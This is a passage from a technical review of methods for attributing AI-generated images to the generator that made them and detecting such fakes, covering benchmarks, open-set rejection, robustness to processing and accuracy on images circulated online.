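| Which of eight sampling algorithms? | 20.2% | 12.5% |
| Which of ten numbers of denoising steps, Stable Diffusion 2.0? | 26.0% | 10% |
| Which of ten numbers of denoising steps, SDXL? | 56.6% | 10% |
| Which of ten seeds, Stable Diffusion 2.0? | 98.8% | 10% |
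| Which of ten seeds, SDXL? | 99.9% | 10% |

Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.5 share an architecture and differ in how long they trained. The classifier could barely tell them apart, even with 20,000 training images per version, whereas ten separately trained ProGANs had been easy to separate. A likely reason is that the ProGANs started from different random weights, while the Stable Diffusion versions are stages of related training runs.

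Xu and colleagues connect the result for seeds to the similar-looking one for ProGAN, but "seed" means different things in the two experiments. For ProGAN, the seed set the network's initial weights before training, so each seed produced a different generator. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, it sets the noise from which an already trained model makes an image. All images with the same seed start from identical noise, and the classifier can evidently recognise what remains of it. This doesn't help identify which model made the image, and someone using the model normally gets a new seed each time.

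Later work confirms that attribution errors occur mainly between closely related generators. *A Multi-View and Confusion-Guided Ensemble Framework for Robust Synthetic Image Attribution* (2026) describes a 2026 attribution challenge entry that scored 99.2% on the final test. The entry confused Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 more often than any other pair.

Customised models can be harder still. *Intra-Architecture Source Attribution for Stable Diffusion* (2026) covers ten models derived from SDXL, including popular versions tuned for photographs, anime or other styles. Accuracy on images unlike those in training was 88.6%, but varied greatly by model. The attributor recognised 985 of 1,000 images from DreamShaper but 708 of 1,000 from Juggernaut. It assigned 149 of the Juggernaut images to RealVis, another model tuned for photographic realism. It also tended to mistake images from several of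 the other models for output from SDXL itself.

The choice of sources can keep such errors out of a benchmark. For *Few-Shot Synthetic Image Attribution* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues collected images from 45 generators but deliberately excluded fine-tuned variants because their features are so similar. That makes sense for studying differences between architectures, but it leaves out a case that investigators are likely to meet.

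Some recent systems identify the model family and the version separately. *DNA* (2026) first identifies the family and then chooses among its versions. An investigator can then name the family with some confidence even if the version remains uncertain.

### Edited and processed images

People often edit a generated image with a second tool, which adds traces of its own. Xu and colleagues simulated this by regenerating part of every test image with either SDXL's inpainting model or Photoshop's Generative Fill. They then ran their best image-and-prompt attributor, which had not seen edited images in training:

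| Share of the image regenerated | SDXL inpainting | Photoshop Generative Fill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Up to 15% | 65.0% | 88.2% |
| 15–30% | 61.6% | 85.4% |
| 30–60% | 55.6% | 71.9% |

The researchers suggest that SDXL inpainting hurt attribution more because SDXL was one of the candidate generators, so the edits made images look more like SDXL's.

Some of the loss may also have come from changes outside the edited area. Even the smallest SDXL edits caused a drop of 26 points, and edits covering 30% to 60% of the image added only about nine more. Inpainting with a latent diffusion model can pass the whole image through the autoencoder, which changes pixels outside the edited area unless the software restores the originals. If that happened here, even a small edit would have altered traces across the entire image.

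They also enlarged 30 images from three generators with Magnific AI, a tool that adds fine texture. Accuracy at naming the generator fell from 93.3% to 70.0%, a difference of only seven images. Chance accuracy was 33.3%.

Ordinary processing makes related versions of a generator harder to tell apart. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) reports 99.8% accuracy on clean images from seven generators, including Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and 3 and FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. Accuracy fell to about 85% after image processing and to 87.2% on images shared through online platforms. The method mistook only 0.2% of clean Stable Diffusion 2 images for Stable Diffusion 1, but this error rate rose to between 18% and 22% after processing or sharing. The features that distinguish the two versions are apparently much less durable than those that distinguish either from most other models.

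### Attribution of current generators

Newer generators are not necessarily harder to tell apart. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues tested HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. These were the four highest-ranked open models in June 2026 on Text-to-Image Arena, where people vote on images without knowing which models made them.

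Every model received the same prompts, one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and generated four images per prompt. A ResNet-50 trained on 800 of the categories identified the source model with 100% accuracy on the other 200. It was still 98.9% accurate on images from prompts that describe relations between several things, such as "a bird eats a snake". All the images measured 1,024 pixels a side, so the classifier could not use size to identify the source.

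However, the training and test images all use the same four seeds. Classifiers can recognise seeds well, so the network may have learned how each model renders those four noise patterns. Testing it on images made with new seeds would show whether it did. The list also contains four models from different developers but no two versions of the same model, which is the case that causes most errors elsewhere.

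A smaller experiment covered commercial services: GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana 2.1, Grok Imagine 2.0 and Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro. For each service, the researchers had 157 training images and 40 test images:

| Classifier | Sources | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on the images | 4 services | 69.6% |
| Small network on 38 texture measurements | 4 services | 98.3% |
| Small network on 38 texture measurements | 4 services and 4 open models | 97.3% |

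The texture measurements include how often particular brightness levels occur next to each other and how each pixel's brightness compares with its neighbours'. The ResNet-50 had to learn useful features from only 628 images, which probably explains its much lower accuracy.

The 98.3% result shows that unprocessed images from current services still differ clearly, but not necessarily because of how the models generate them. Services may save files differently or add invisible watermarks, and either could affect fine texture. The test used the services' original output, without the compression and resizing that images usually undergo online.

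### Fingerprints, content and style

If attributors relied only on fingerprints, which are the same whatever an image shows, changing the prompts would make little difference. Xu and colleagues tested this by training on one kind of prompt and testing on the other, with the same generators and the same number of training images:

| Training prompts | Tested on COCO captions | Tested on GPT-4 prompts |
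|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 89.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4 prompts | 71.1% | 79.4% |
| Both | 85.8% | 81.1% |

They conclude that the attributor uses visible content. It cannot rely on content alone, since 69.2% is still more than eight times chance for the twelve generators in this test. Sha and colleagues had seen almost no loss when they moved from COCO to Flickr30k, but both collections describe everyday scenes, so their test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

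Other experiments remove some kinds of information from the image and measure what remains. To capture style, Xu and colleagues passed each image through a pretrained network, which produces many maps of where particular patterns occur. They then measured how similar each pair of maps was:

G_jk = Σ_p F_j(p) · F_k(p) / (‖F_j‖ · ‖F_k‖)

Here F_j(p) is the strength of pattern j at position p, and ‖F_j‖ is the length of the map F_j treated as a vector. G_jk is large if patterns j and k tend to occur in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table of G_jk values describes textures and colour combinations but not the arrangement of the scene.

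An attributor given only these values was 92.8% accurate, slightly better than the best one trained from scratch on the images. It also confused related models, such as Midjourney 5.2 and 6, less often. An attributor given only object outlines and the prompt was 17.7% accurate, about twice chance. Layout therefore differs between generators, but texture and colour are far more informative.

This doesn't fully separate style from fingerprints, because a faint periodic pattern that upsampling leaves is also a texture. Removing fine detail is a better test. Accuracy fell only modestly when the researchers blurred the images or added noise and retrained the attributor on the altered images.

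Peng and colleagues went further and shrank whole images to 8 by 8 pixels. A ResNet-50 trained on these images was 99.2% accurate, and with 2 by 2 pixels it still reached 84.7%. Shrinking images this much removes any upsampling pattern, so the network must have used broad differences in colour and brightness. The repeated seeds may have helped especially here, because the starting noise influences where light and dark areas appear.

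Older evidence supports this. When Yu and colleagues reduced their ProGAN faces to 8 by 8 pixels, the classifier still identified the right source 67.4% of the time. Images from separately trained GANs therefore also differed in coarse appearance, even though the GANs had all learned from the same photographs.

Written descriptions of an image can also reveal its source. Peng and colleagues had captioning models describe either the style or the background of each image, then trained a simple classifier on the words. It chose the right model out of four for 66% to 69% of the style descriptions and 71% to 72% of the background descriptions. In the captions, HiDream was associated with windows and brick, FLUX.2 with warm colours, HunyuanImage with sunlight, and Qwen-Image with dark and green scenes, though the prompts had specified none of these features.

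People can use these preferences to some extent. Volunteers asked which of two models had made an image were right 62.6% of the time, and a different group was right 71.6% of the time after a hint to compare style, texture and background.

But the decoder's fine traces cannot be essential in this experiment. When Peng and colleagues passed all the images through the same autoencoder before training and testing, the ResNet-50 remained 100% accurate. Accuracy was still 92.5% after shuffling each image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which destroys the layout but preserves local texture. The sources differ in so many ways that a classifier can use other evidence when one kind is removed.

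Relying on image content makes attribution more robust to compression and resizing, at least if the training images have undergone similar processing, but it also makes the result depend on the user's prompt. For example, asking FLUX.2 for a dark, green forest removes some of the usual signs of that model and adds some of Qwen-Image's. A fingerprint independent of content would be better evidence of origin, but high accuracy on a fixed set of prompts does not show that the attributor has found one.

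An attributor can also mistake images from a generator it wasn't trained on for those of a known generator with a similar style. When Peng and colleagues left HiDream out of the training data, the network assigned 93.3% of HiDream's images to FLUX.2.

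## Naming the source when the generator may be unknown

A closed-set attributor can only answer with a name from its list. It computes a score s_k for each known source k, then uses a function called softmax to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1:

p_k = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The attributor always names the source with the largest share, so it misattributes any image from a generator missing from its training data. When Peng and colleagues left HiDream out of their training data, for example, the network assigned most HiDream images to FLUX.2.

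A large share does not prove that an image is typical of the named source, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a Stable Diffusion image scores 6, 1, 0 and 0 for four known sources, and an image from an unknown generator, which resembles none of them, scores −1, −6, −7 and −7. Softmax gives the top source a 98.8% share in both cases.

### Rejecting low-confidence answers

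Attributors are often less confident about images from unknown sources, so a simple remedy is to label an image "unknown" when the highest probability for any source is below a threshold. Sha and colleagues tried this with DE-FAKE, whose attributor had been trained only on photographs and images from Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE. They added images from their open reimplementation of DALL-E 2 as an unknown fifth source. They tested thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and 0.9 worked best.

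The test favoured the method because the researchers compared thresholds on images from the "unknown" model itself, which an investigator would not have. It also covered only one unknown model. If there were several, the attributor would put all their images in the same "unknown" class.

*Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) describes a broader test with 27 generators. In each of five random splits, the attributor learned 17 generators, and the other 10 served as unknown sources. The AUC for separating known from unknown sources averaged 89.6%. The researchers used only images from known generators to set the threshold, choosing it to accept 95% of them.

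At this threshold, the attributor accepted unknown images from some generators much more often than from others. It confidently attributed most images from DALL-E 3, Grok-2 and Midjourney 6 to known generators. Midjourney 6's successor, Midjourney 7, was among the known generators. Fine-tuned versions of known models were also hard to reject, especially those derived from SDXL. Rejection worked much better for generators unrelated to the known ones.

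*Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution* (Álvarez Urueña, Huertas Tato and Camacho, 2025) reports an AUC of 96.1% on an older benchmark, compared with 81.4% for the best earlier method. It also reports an OSCR of 85.1%. OSCR is the area under a curve that plots the share of images from known sources attributed correctly against the share of images from unknown sources accepted as known.

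These two results are hard to reconcile. If both measures used the same confidence scores, the OSCR should be at most 2.7 points below the AUC, or no lower than about 93%, because the attributor named 97.3% of known images correctly when it could not reject any. The researchers may have calculated the measures from different scores or treated tied scores differently, so the 96.1% warrants some caution.

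### Asking whether one particular model made the image

A company may only want to know whether its own model made an image. Thieu, Zhang and Bai (2026) studied this question for DALL-E 3 in *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution*. Their classifier labels each image "DALL-E 3" or "other", where "other" covers photographs and images from every other generator. The correct label for an image from an unknown generator is therefore "other", although the classifier may not assign it.

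They started with a linear layer on frozen CLIP features. The labelled training set contained 200 DALL-E 3 images and 67 images each from Wukong, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then fine-tuned the layer on unlabelled images from 14 sources, again 67 from each, to imitate a mixed collection from the internet. The fine-tuning solves this problem:

minimise (1/m) Σ_i L(f(u_i), "other"), subject to (1/n) Σ_j L(f(x_j), y_j) ≤ α

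Here f is the classifier, u_i are the m unlabelled images, x_j are the n labelled images with correct labels y_j, and L is the loss, which is larger for worse predictions. The first part pushes the classifier to label all the unlabelled images "other". On its own, this would produce a classifier that labels every image "other". The constraint prevents that by limiting the average loss on the labelled images to α, which the researchers set at twice the average loss before fine-tuning.

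In practice, Thieu and colleagues minimise the labelled loss plus λ times the unlabelled loss and choose λ so that the labelled loss stays close to the limit. The unlabelled set includes 67 DALL-E 3 images, which the method wrongly treats as "other". They found that fine-tuning still helped when DALL-E 3 images made up about half of the unlabelled set.

The table gives the AUC for separating DALL-E 3 images from those of each other generator:

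| Other generator | Labelled images only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Wukong | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Midjourney | 92.5% | 93.6% |
| Firefly | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| SDXL | 86.2% | 90.3% |

The last three generators contributed no labelled images, so the middle column measures performance on unseen generators. The right-hand column does not, because the unlabelled set contained images from all three. It shows how much some unlabelled examples of a generator help, not how well the method would handle a generator released later.

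The constraint itself added little. Thieu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the classifier labels the unlabelled images it is at least 90% confident about, then trains on those labels. This raised the average AUC for the three difficult generators from 90.4% to 92.2%, compared with 92.7% for the constrained method.

Some of the difficulty may come from the data. The Firefly and SDXL images came from Synthbuster, while the labelled images made by other generators came from GenImage. Differences in subject matter or image processing between the two collections could have lowered the AUC, even if the generators' own traces were no harder to recognise.

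### Retrieving the closest stored example

Another approach is to store a few images from each generator and find the one most similar to the image under investigation. In *Attribution as Retrieval*, Wang and colleagues call their version LIDA, short for "low-bit-plane-based deepfake attribution". Adding a new generator requires only a few example images, and an investigator can look at the retrieved image as well as the generator's name.

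LIDA first removes most of the visible scene. A computer stores each colour value, from 0 to 255, as eight binary digits. LIDA keeps the last three, which give the remainder after division by 8. It then sets the value to 0 if all three digits are 0, and to 255 otherwise. For one pixel, this could give:

| Colour | Value | Binary | Last three digits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 173 | 10101101 | 101 | 255 |
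| Green | 96 | 01100000 | 000 | 0 |
| Blue | 57 | 00111001 | 001 | 255 |

The result marks which colour values are exact multiples of 8. Wang and colleagues call it a fingerprint, although it describes a single image rather than a pattern averaged over many. It is so sensitive that changing a green value from 96 to 97 would turn the 0 into 255.

The rest of the method has three steps:

1. Train a modified ResNet-50 to recognise the subjects of ImageNet photographs from their fingerprints. This teaches the network to represent fine structure without using any AI images.
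2. Fine-tune it on the stored AI images and an equal number of photographs. One part of the loss draws images from the same source together, and another separates AI images from photographs.
3. Compute the features of the image under investigation, find the stored image with the highest cosine similarity, and give the image that source's name.

On GenImage, the network had to choose between photographs and eight generators, so a random guess would be right 11.1% of the time. LIDA's average accuracy was 40.4% with one stored example per generator, 54.1% with five and 54.0% with ten. (The individual one-example results below actually average 41.5%.)

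| True source | One example | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 21.5% | 83.4% |
| BigGAN | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| Midjourney | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| GLIDE | 40.2% | 55.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.5% | 50.3% |
| ADM | 23.6% | 47.2% |
| VQDM | 52.8% | 45.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32.2% | 23.6% |
| Wukong | 30.2% | 13.1% |

More than half of the improvement came from photographs. For the eight generators alone, average accuracy rose only from 44.0% to 50.4%, and it fell for four of them.

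Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong share a basic design, and LIDA could not reliably tell them apart. With ten examples, its accuracy on the three averaged 29.0%, below the 33.3% expected from recognising the shared design and then guessing among them.

LIDA was much more accurate when it only had to sort images into four groups: photographs, BigGAN, Midjourney and the six other generators combined. Its accuracy was 77.5% with one example per group and 88.7% with ten, compared with 25% by chance. Image size may have helped, because BigGAN and Midjourney each have an image size that no other generator in GenImage uses.

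Results on WildFake, which covers a wider range of generators, suggest that identifying the broad family is not always this easy. When the choices were photographs, GANs, diffusion models and one other type, accuracy with ten examples was 72.5%. LIDA recognised only 35.7% of the GAN images, although it had been almost perfect on GenImage's single GAN.

LIDA's retrieval always finds a closest stored image, so it gives a wrong name to an image from a generator with no stored examples. To reject such images, it would need a minimum similarity for accepting a match, which Wang and colleagues did not test for attribution. Their tests cover generators that are new to the network but already have images in the database.

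### Learning features that suit new generators

Stored examples are more useful if the network has already learned to separate many other generators. Wu and colleagues built their few-shot attributor, OmniDFA, on this idea. They divided their 45 generators into three groups of 15, trained on two groups and tested on the third, then rotated the groups. For each test, they gave OmniDFA ten example images from each candidate source, none of which it had seen in training.

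OmniDFA examines a shrunken copy of the whole image and a crop at full resolution, so that it can use both the overall appearance and fine detail. Its training brings the features of images from the same generator closer together than those of images from different generators. The comparison below includes DNA-Det, an earlier method for recognising a generator's architecture, and FSD, a detector that also learns to compare images with a few examples:

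| Method | Choosing among 5 unseen generators | Choosing among 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| DNA-Det | 49.5% | 28.3% |
| Community Forensics detector | 59.9% | 38.8% |
| FSD | 73.3% | 52.3% |
| OmniDFA | 75.3% | 53.5% |

The Community Forensics detector was trained only to separate real from fake images, but its features were more useful for this task than DNA-Det's. Training on images from thousands of generators apparently helps a network tell them apart, even without labels naming the source. OmniDFA's lead over FSD was small, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the number of candidate generators increased from five to 15. Accuracy rose quickly up to ten examples per generator and more slowly after that.

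Álvarez Urueña and colleagues used similar training but stored 150 images per generator. Their classifier labels an image by a vote among the 11 stored images with the closest features. They trained several versions of the network on photographs and images from three GenImage generators, then tested each version on all eight.

An attributor's F1 score for a generator is high only if it finds most of that generator's images and rarely attributes other images to it. The version trained on ADM, VQDM and BigGAN had an average F1 score of 97.3% on the sources in its training set and 52.3% on the other five generators. It scored 95.0% for GLIDE but 32.3% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 36.2% for version 1.5 and 39.9% for Wukong. Storing 5,000 images per unseen generator instead of 150 raised accuracy by only about seven points.

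The comparison does not establish the researchers' conclusion that the network learns more useful features from some generators than from others, because changing the training generators also changes which ones are left to test as unseen sources. A version trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, GLIDE and Wukong scored higher on unseen generators, at 63.6%, but that test no longer included two of the three generators that are hardest to separate. Even a version trained on all eight generators did not separate those three clearly.

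Another version, whose network was trained only on photographs and ProGAN images, shows how little GAN training helps in identifying which diffusion model made an image. With 150 stored examples of each source, it scored 88.1% on BigGAN but no more than 34.4% on any of the other seven generators. The same network still told real GenImage images from fake ones with 91.3% accuracy.

### Regenerating the image from an inferred prompt

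If the candidate models are available, an investigator can ask each one for a similar picture. Li, Qian and Zhang (2024), in *Regeneration Based Training-free Attribution of Fake Images*, do this in four steps:

1. Use the captioning model BLIP to infer a prompt from the image.
2. Give the prompt to each candidate model and generate a set of images.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between the CLIP features of the original image and each new one.
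4. Name the model whose images are most similar.

Attribution was 88.2% accurate for Stable Diffusion 1.5, Latent Diffusion and GLIDE, with 100 new images from each model. Accuracy was 79.9% when the researchers added DALL-E mini and used 50 images from each. Using the true prompts instead of inferred ones raised these figures to 97.2% and 95.7%, with only 20 images per model, so inferring the prompt causes much of the error.

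A version of DE-FAKE trained on the same candidates was about 95% accurate in both tests, even with BLIP captions. Regeneration avoids that training, but it takes about 13 seconds to examine each image using 100 new images per model, whereas DE-FAKE takes less than 0.05 seconds. Regeneration also requires access to the right version of every candidate, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn an old model. It always names one of the candidates, so it needs a rule for rejecting images that match none of them well.

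### Grouping images from the same unknown source

An investigator may be able to tell that several images came from the same generator without being able to name it. This could help connect the accounts that posted them, although many unrelated people may use that generator.

*Face-trace* (2026) rejects generated faces that do not match a known source, then groups the rejected images. *EchoTrace* (2026) needs neither source labels nor the number of generators in advance. Both methods work only with faces. Both papers cite forensic self-descriptions, a 2025 method for detection, open-set attribution and grouping. It summarises the fine pixel patterns of each image as the settings of a small statistical model, which an investigator can compare between images.

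### How well attribution survives processing

Ordinary compression and resizing weaken generator traces but do not always destroy them. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* tested its method on images processed at strengths not used in fitting. Two versions of the method had average AUCs of 94.1% and 96.5%, compared with 76.9% for an earlier method. Both stayed at 90% or above on images shrunk to less than 40% of their original area.

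The remaining evidence can still depend on the kind of image. *Diffusion Model Attribution via Spectral Coupling of Denoiser Responses* (2026) reports a test with eight candidate models and strong JPEG compression. Depending on the classification rule, accuracy was 76% to 93% for images from one set of prompts, but 56% to 87% for images from COCO captions. Each set of prompts had only 160 test images.

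Li and colleagues found that comparing content and style can withstand image processing better than a trained classifier. In their four-model test, blurring, light compression or halving the image size reduced the regeneration method's accuracy from 79.9% to between 65% and 74%. The accuracy of the retrained DE-FAKE classifier fell from 94.7% to between 52% and 85%. Both methods use CLIP features, so CLIP alone cannot explain the difference. DE-FAKE had probably learned finer distinctions between the sources, which processing then obscured.

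Wu and colleagues' results suggest that suitable training can reduce these losses. OmniDFA was robust to compression and blurring at the strengths used in its training data, but stronger blurring noticeably lowered its accuracy. A high score on original files therefore does not show how reliably a method can attribute copies from social media, whose processing history is usually unknown.

### Attribution as evidence against an owner or user

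Sha et al. and Li et al. present attribution as a way to hold a model's owner responsible for misuse. For that purpose, the most important error is naming a model that did not make the image. Thieu et al. cite OpenAI's report on its DALL-E 3 classifier, which flagged about 5–10% of images from other AI models as DALL-E images.

As with detection, the consequences of a given error rate depend on how common DALL-E 3 images are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI images came from DALL-E 3 and the classifier recognised all 50. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of the other 950, or about 48 images, a flagged image would have a 51% chance of coming from DALL-E 3. If it wrongly flagged 10%, the chance would be 34%. Other evidence pointing to DALL-E 3 would raise these figures.

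Nobody can measure an attributor's error rate on a generator without images from that generator. An average over other generators is a poor substitute, because the errors in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* were concentrated in a few unknown models and in relatives of known ones. Confidence scores don't solve the problem either, because the attributor often assigned high confidence to the wrong source.

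Even a correct attribution identifies only the model, not the person who used it. Anyone can download and run an open model such as Stable Diffusion, and its developer normally has no record of the images they make. People also distribute fine-tuned versions, which attribution methods easily confuse with the original. Evidence that supports only the Stable Diffusion family cannot establish who released the particular version, let alone who wrote the prompt.

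The operator of a commercial service may have records of prompts, accounts and outputs, so attribution can suggest which company to ask. A matching record would be much stronger evidence of who made the image than the attribution itself. Even then, the service may only have edited a photograph.

An image labelled "unknown" may still have come from a known generator. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* sets its threshold to reject 5% of images from known generators, and processing an image can make its true source harder to recognise.

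## Accuracy on current generators and on images in circulation

The best detectors of 2026 usually have AUCs above 90% on files straight from recent generators. They do much worse on fakes that people have shared online as evidence for some claim. In an October 2026 test on such images, ten specialised detectors found 28% of the fakes on average. General-purpose AI models that accept images found 52%, partly because they can draw on information about the places and events shown.

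### Files straight from recent generators

Giakoumoglou and colleagues checked whether their detector FOX works on generators newer than its development data. They had used Chameleon, released in December 2024, to decide when to stop training, so they averaged the results separately for 14 generators released after that month. FOX's mean AUC on these was 93.4%, compared with 96.1% on all 33 generators in the test. The best of four other detectors trained on the same data, a retrained B-Free, reached 88.8%.

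Three of the 14 generators make video, and FOX did especially well on those, with AUCs above 99%. Its mean on the other 11 is 91.8%. Results also varied widely between image generators, and a high AUC often went with many missed fakes at the fixed threshold of 0.5:

| Generator | AUC | Accuracy | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 5.0 | 99.3% | 97.2% | 90% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 97.3% | 89.3% | 62% |
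| Midjourney v7 | 96.6% | 79.2% | 58% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 94.9% | 72.9% | 46% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 90.7% | 76.3% | 26% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 53.6% | 53.8% | 8% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published accuracies. FOX was 99.8% accurate on Stable Diffusion 1.3, with equal numbers of fakes and photographs, so it can have flagged at most about 0.5% of the photographs. The tests on other generators used the same photographs, so nearly all the errors there must be missed fakes. Each GPT-Image-2 comparison had 474 fakes and 1,000 photographs. An accuracy of 76.3% means about 349 errors, so FOX missed almost three quarters of the fakes. A detector that labelled every image real would have been 68% accurate on the same set.

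A lower threshold would help with most of these generators, because FOX ranks their fakes well against real photographs. It would not help with FLUX.2 Klein, where FOX's ranking is hardly better than chance. DE-FAKE, the 2022 detector from Sha and colleagues, had an AUC of 86.5% on the FLUX.2 Klein images, so they do differ from the photographs in some way. Over all 14 newer generators, DE-FAKE's AUC averages 83.9%. That is well below FOX's average, but DE-FAKE's AUC varies much less between generators.

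The spherical-prototype detector from Guo and colleagues had better results at a fixed threshold, although on somewhat older generators. It trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and photographs from GenImage, then classified images from seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Source of the fakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | Eight older generators | 98.6% |
| AIGI-Holmes | Ten diffusion and autoregressive generators | 99.7% |
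| AIGI-Now | Nine commercial and open generators | 96.0% |
| Chameleon | Online art communities | 96.1% |
| CommunityAI | Online art communities | 96.7% |
| SocialRF | Social media | 95.0% |
| WildRF | Social media | 98.3% |

AIGI-Now includes images from GPT-4o, the first Nano Banana and several versions of FLUX.1. Half of its images were generated from ordinary COCO captions. The other half were generated from surreal versions of those captions, then processed further to disrupt fine traces. The detector was slightly more accurate on the surreal half (97.4%) than on the ordinary half (94.6%), so it evidently doesn't depend on the finest pixel patterns. Its lowest accuracy was 85.7%, on ordinary images from the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext.

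The next best detector in this comparison, OmniAID, averaged 73.3% over the seven benchmarks. That gap is larger than the one between the versions people can download, because Guo and colleagues restricted every method to the same Stable Diffusion training images. OmniAID reached 59.9% on WildRF when restricted this way, but the released version, trained on broader data, reached 98.6% in a separate test.

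Other recent detectors score just as highly on standard benchmarks. *HEDGE* (2026), which combines several networks, reports a mean balanced accuracy of 98.3% on five of them, and about the same after JPEG compression or resizing. People do far worse. Das's analysis for Epoch AI, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that US adults recognised about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of images from models released since 2025.

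### Public detectors without retraining

Someone who downloads a detector will usually run it unmodified. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 versions of 16 public detectors this way on 12 data sets, always at a threshold of 0.5. The best detector, from the Community Forensics project, averaged 75.0% accuracy, and the worst, a version of the Wang detector, averaged 37.5%.

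The 75.0% figure is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. A summary table lists the same detector at 78.0%, and the full results list three versions of it, with average scores of 81%, 88% and 94%, the last over only 11 data sets. Nine other detectors each have the same score, to three decimal places, on Chameleon as on an unrelated set of diffusion images. So many matches suggest a copying error.

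It is also unclear what the scores measure. UnivFD's accuracy on the Community Forensics test set is 0.2%. The set probably contained only fakes in this test, which would make the "accuracy" recall. If half of the images had been photographs, UnivFD would have had to mislabel almost every photograph as well as almost every fake. The sets of GPT-4o and Nano Banana images probably contained only fakes too. An average over all 12 data sets would then mix recall with accuracy and give too little weight to false alarms.

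The paper also misdescribes UnivFD as a frequency-based detector, when it uses CLIP features, and Chameleon as the output of a single model with that name. Several authors work at Scam.ai, which sells detection and could benefit if free alternatives score poorly. The scores still have some value, but only very large differences between detectors mean much.

SAFE, a public detector, scored 99.8% on GenImage and 3.2% on the Community Forensics test set. On a collection of fakes from 46 generators, a detector called AIDE scored 53.5% when trained on GenImage and 4.7% when trained on ProGAN, with no other difference between the two versions. This agrees with the more careful experiments on training data. The Community Forensics detector ranked first on eight of the 12 data sets, as we would expect from its training on images from thousands of generators.

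Ren and colleagues also report that detectors on average recognised 18% of images from Firefly 4, 21% from FLUX.1 Dev and 24% from Midjourney v7. These averages include many detectors from the GAN era, so they are a poor guide to how well the best current detector would do.

### Images processed or shared online

Uploading an image usually means compressing and resizing it. The NTIRE 2026 challenge, a competition at a major computer vision conference, simulated this with 36 kinds of image transformation. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a data set of 108,750 photographs and 185,750 fakes from 42 generators. The challenge had 511 registered participants, and 20 teams submitted valid final entries. The organisers ranked the entries by AUC, so a badly placed threshold did not lower a team's rank.

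For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) shared images through three real social networks instead of simulating the platforms' processing. Their data set of 600,000 images therefore includes the changes the platforms made to the files.

A third way is to collect images that other people have already posted. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) does this with ITW-SM, a set of 5,000 photographs and 5,000 AI images from major social platforms. The researchers compared network designs, pretrained encoders, training data and ways of preparing the image. Better choices among these raised the AUC of several existing detectors by an average of 26.87%, but a larger training set or more pretraining did not always help.

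AIGIBench mixes images from known generators with images from social networks and art communities. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, ran ten visual detectors on it, on ITW-SM and on several other collections. These detectors examine only the image and output a score. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five of them. RRDataset contains images that have gone through online platforms or that someone has captured again from a screen, and the last column is the researchers' own benchmark:

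| Detector | AIGIBench | ITW-SM | RRDataset | Mean of eight benchmarks | WildAIGC-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 90.7% | 95.0% | 60.6% |
| OmniAID | 80.8% | 95.7% | 84.9% | 91.0% | 62.5% |
| B-Free | 84.8% | 89.7% | 71.9% | 86.9% | 66.6% |
| DDA | 85.0% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 85.1% | 64.6% |
| DRCT | 75.9% | 73.0% | 60.4% | 69.0% | 57.8% |

The researchers built PE-518 as a baseline by attaching a small classifier to the Perception Encoder and training both on three public collections. One of these, WildRF, is also among the eight benchmarks. The 518 in the name is the width of the input image in pixels.

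Four of these five detectors are at least 87% accurate on ITW-SM, so posting an image on social media does not by itself make them fail. But the AI images in ITW-SM come from accounts and communities that openly share generated pictures. People there tend to post pictures that show off what a generator can do, rather than the ordinary-looking ones someone would want for faking evidence.

### Fakes that circulated as evidence

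WildAIGC-Bench contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 photographs. Instead of looking for the output of particular generators, Yu and colleagues followed news events and online claims:

1. Scheduled searches with GPT, Gemini and Qwen models look for suspicious images on news sites, fact-checking sites and in related posts.
2. A GPT model screens the candidates and drafts a label for each, with the evidence for it.
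3. Human reviewers check that the evidence concerns that particular image. They accept a creator's admission, a comparison with the original photograph, a visible generator mark or a published investigation.
4. The reviewers remove duplicates, uncertain cases and obviously stylised artwork, but keep screenshots and heavily compressed files.

The third step matters because a false story often comes with a genuine photograph from another time or place. Such a photograph counts as real here, even if its caption is misleading. The images were chosen without using any detector, so the benchmark isn't limited to fakes that are easy or hard for a particular detector.

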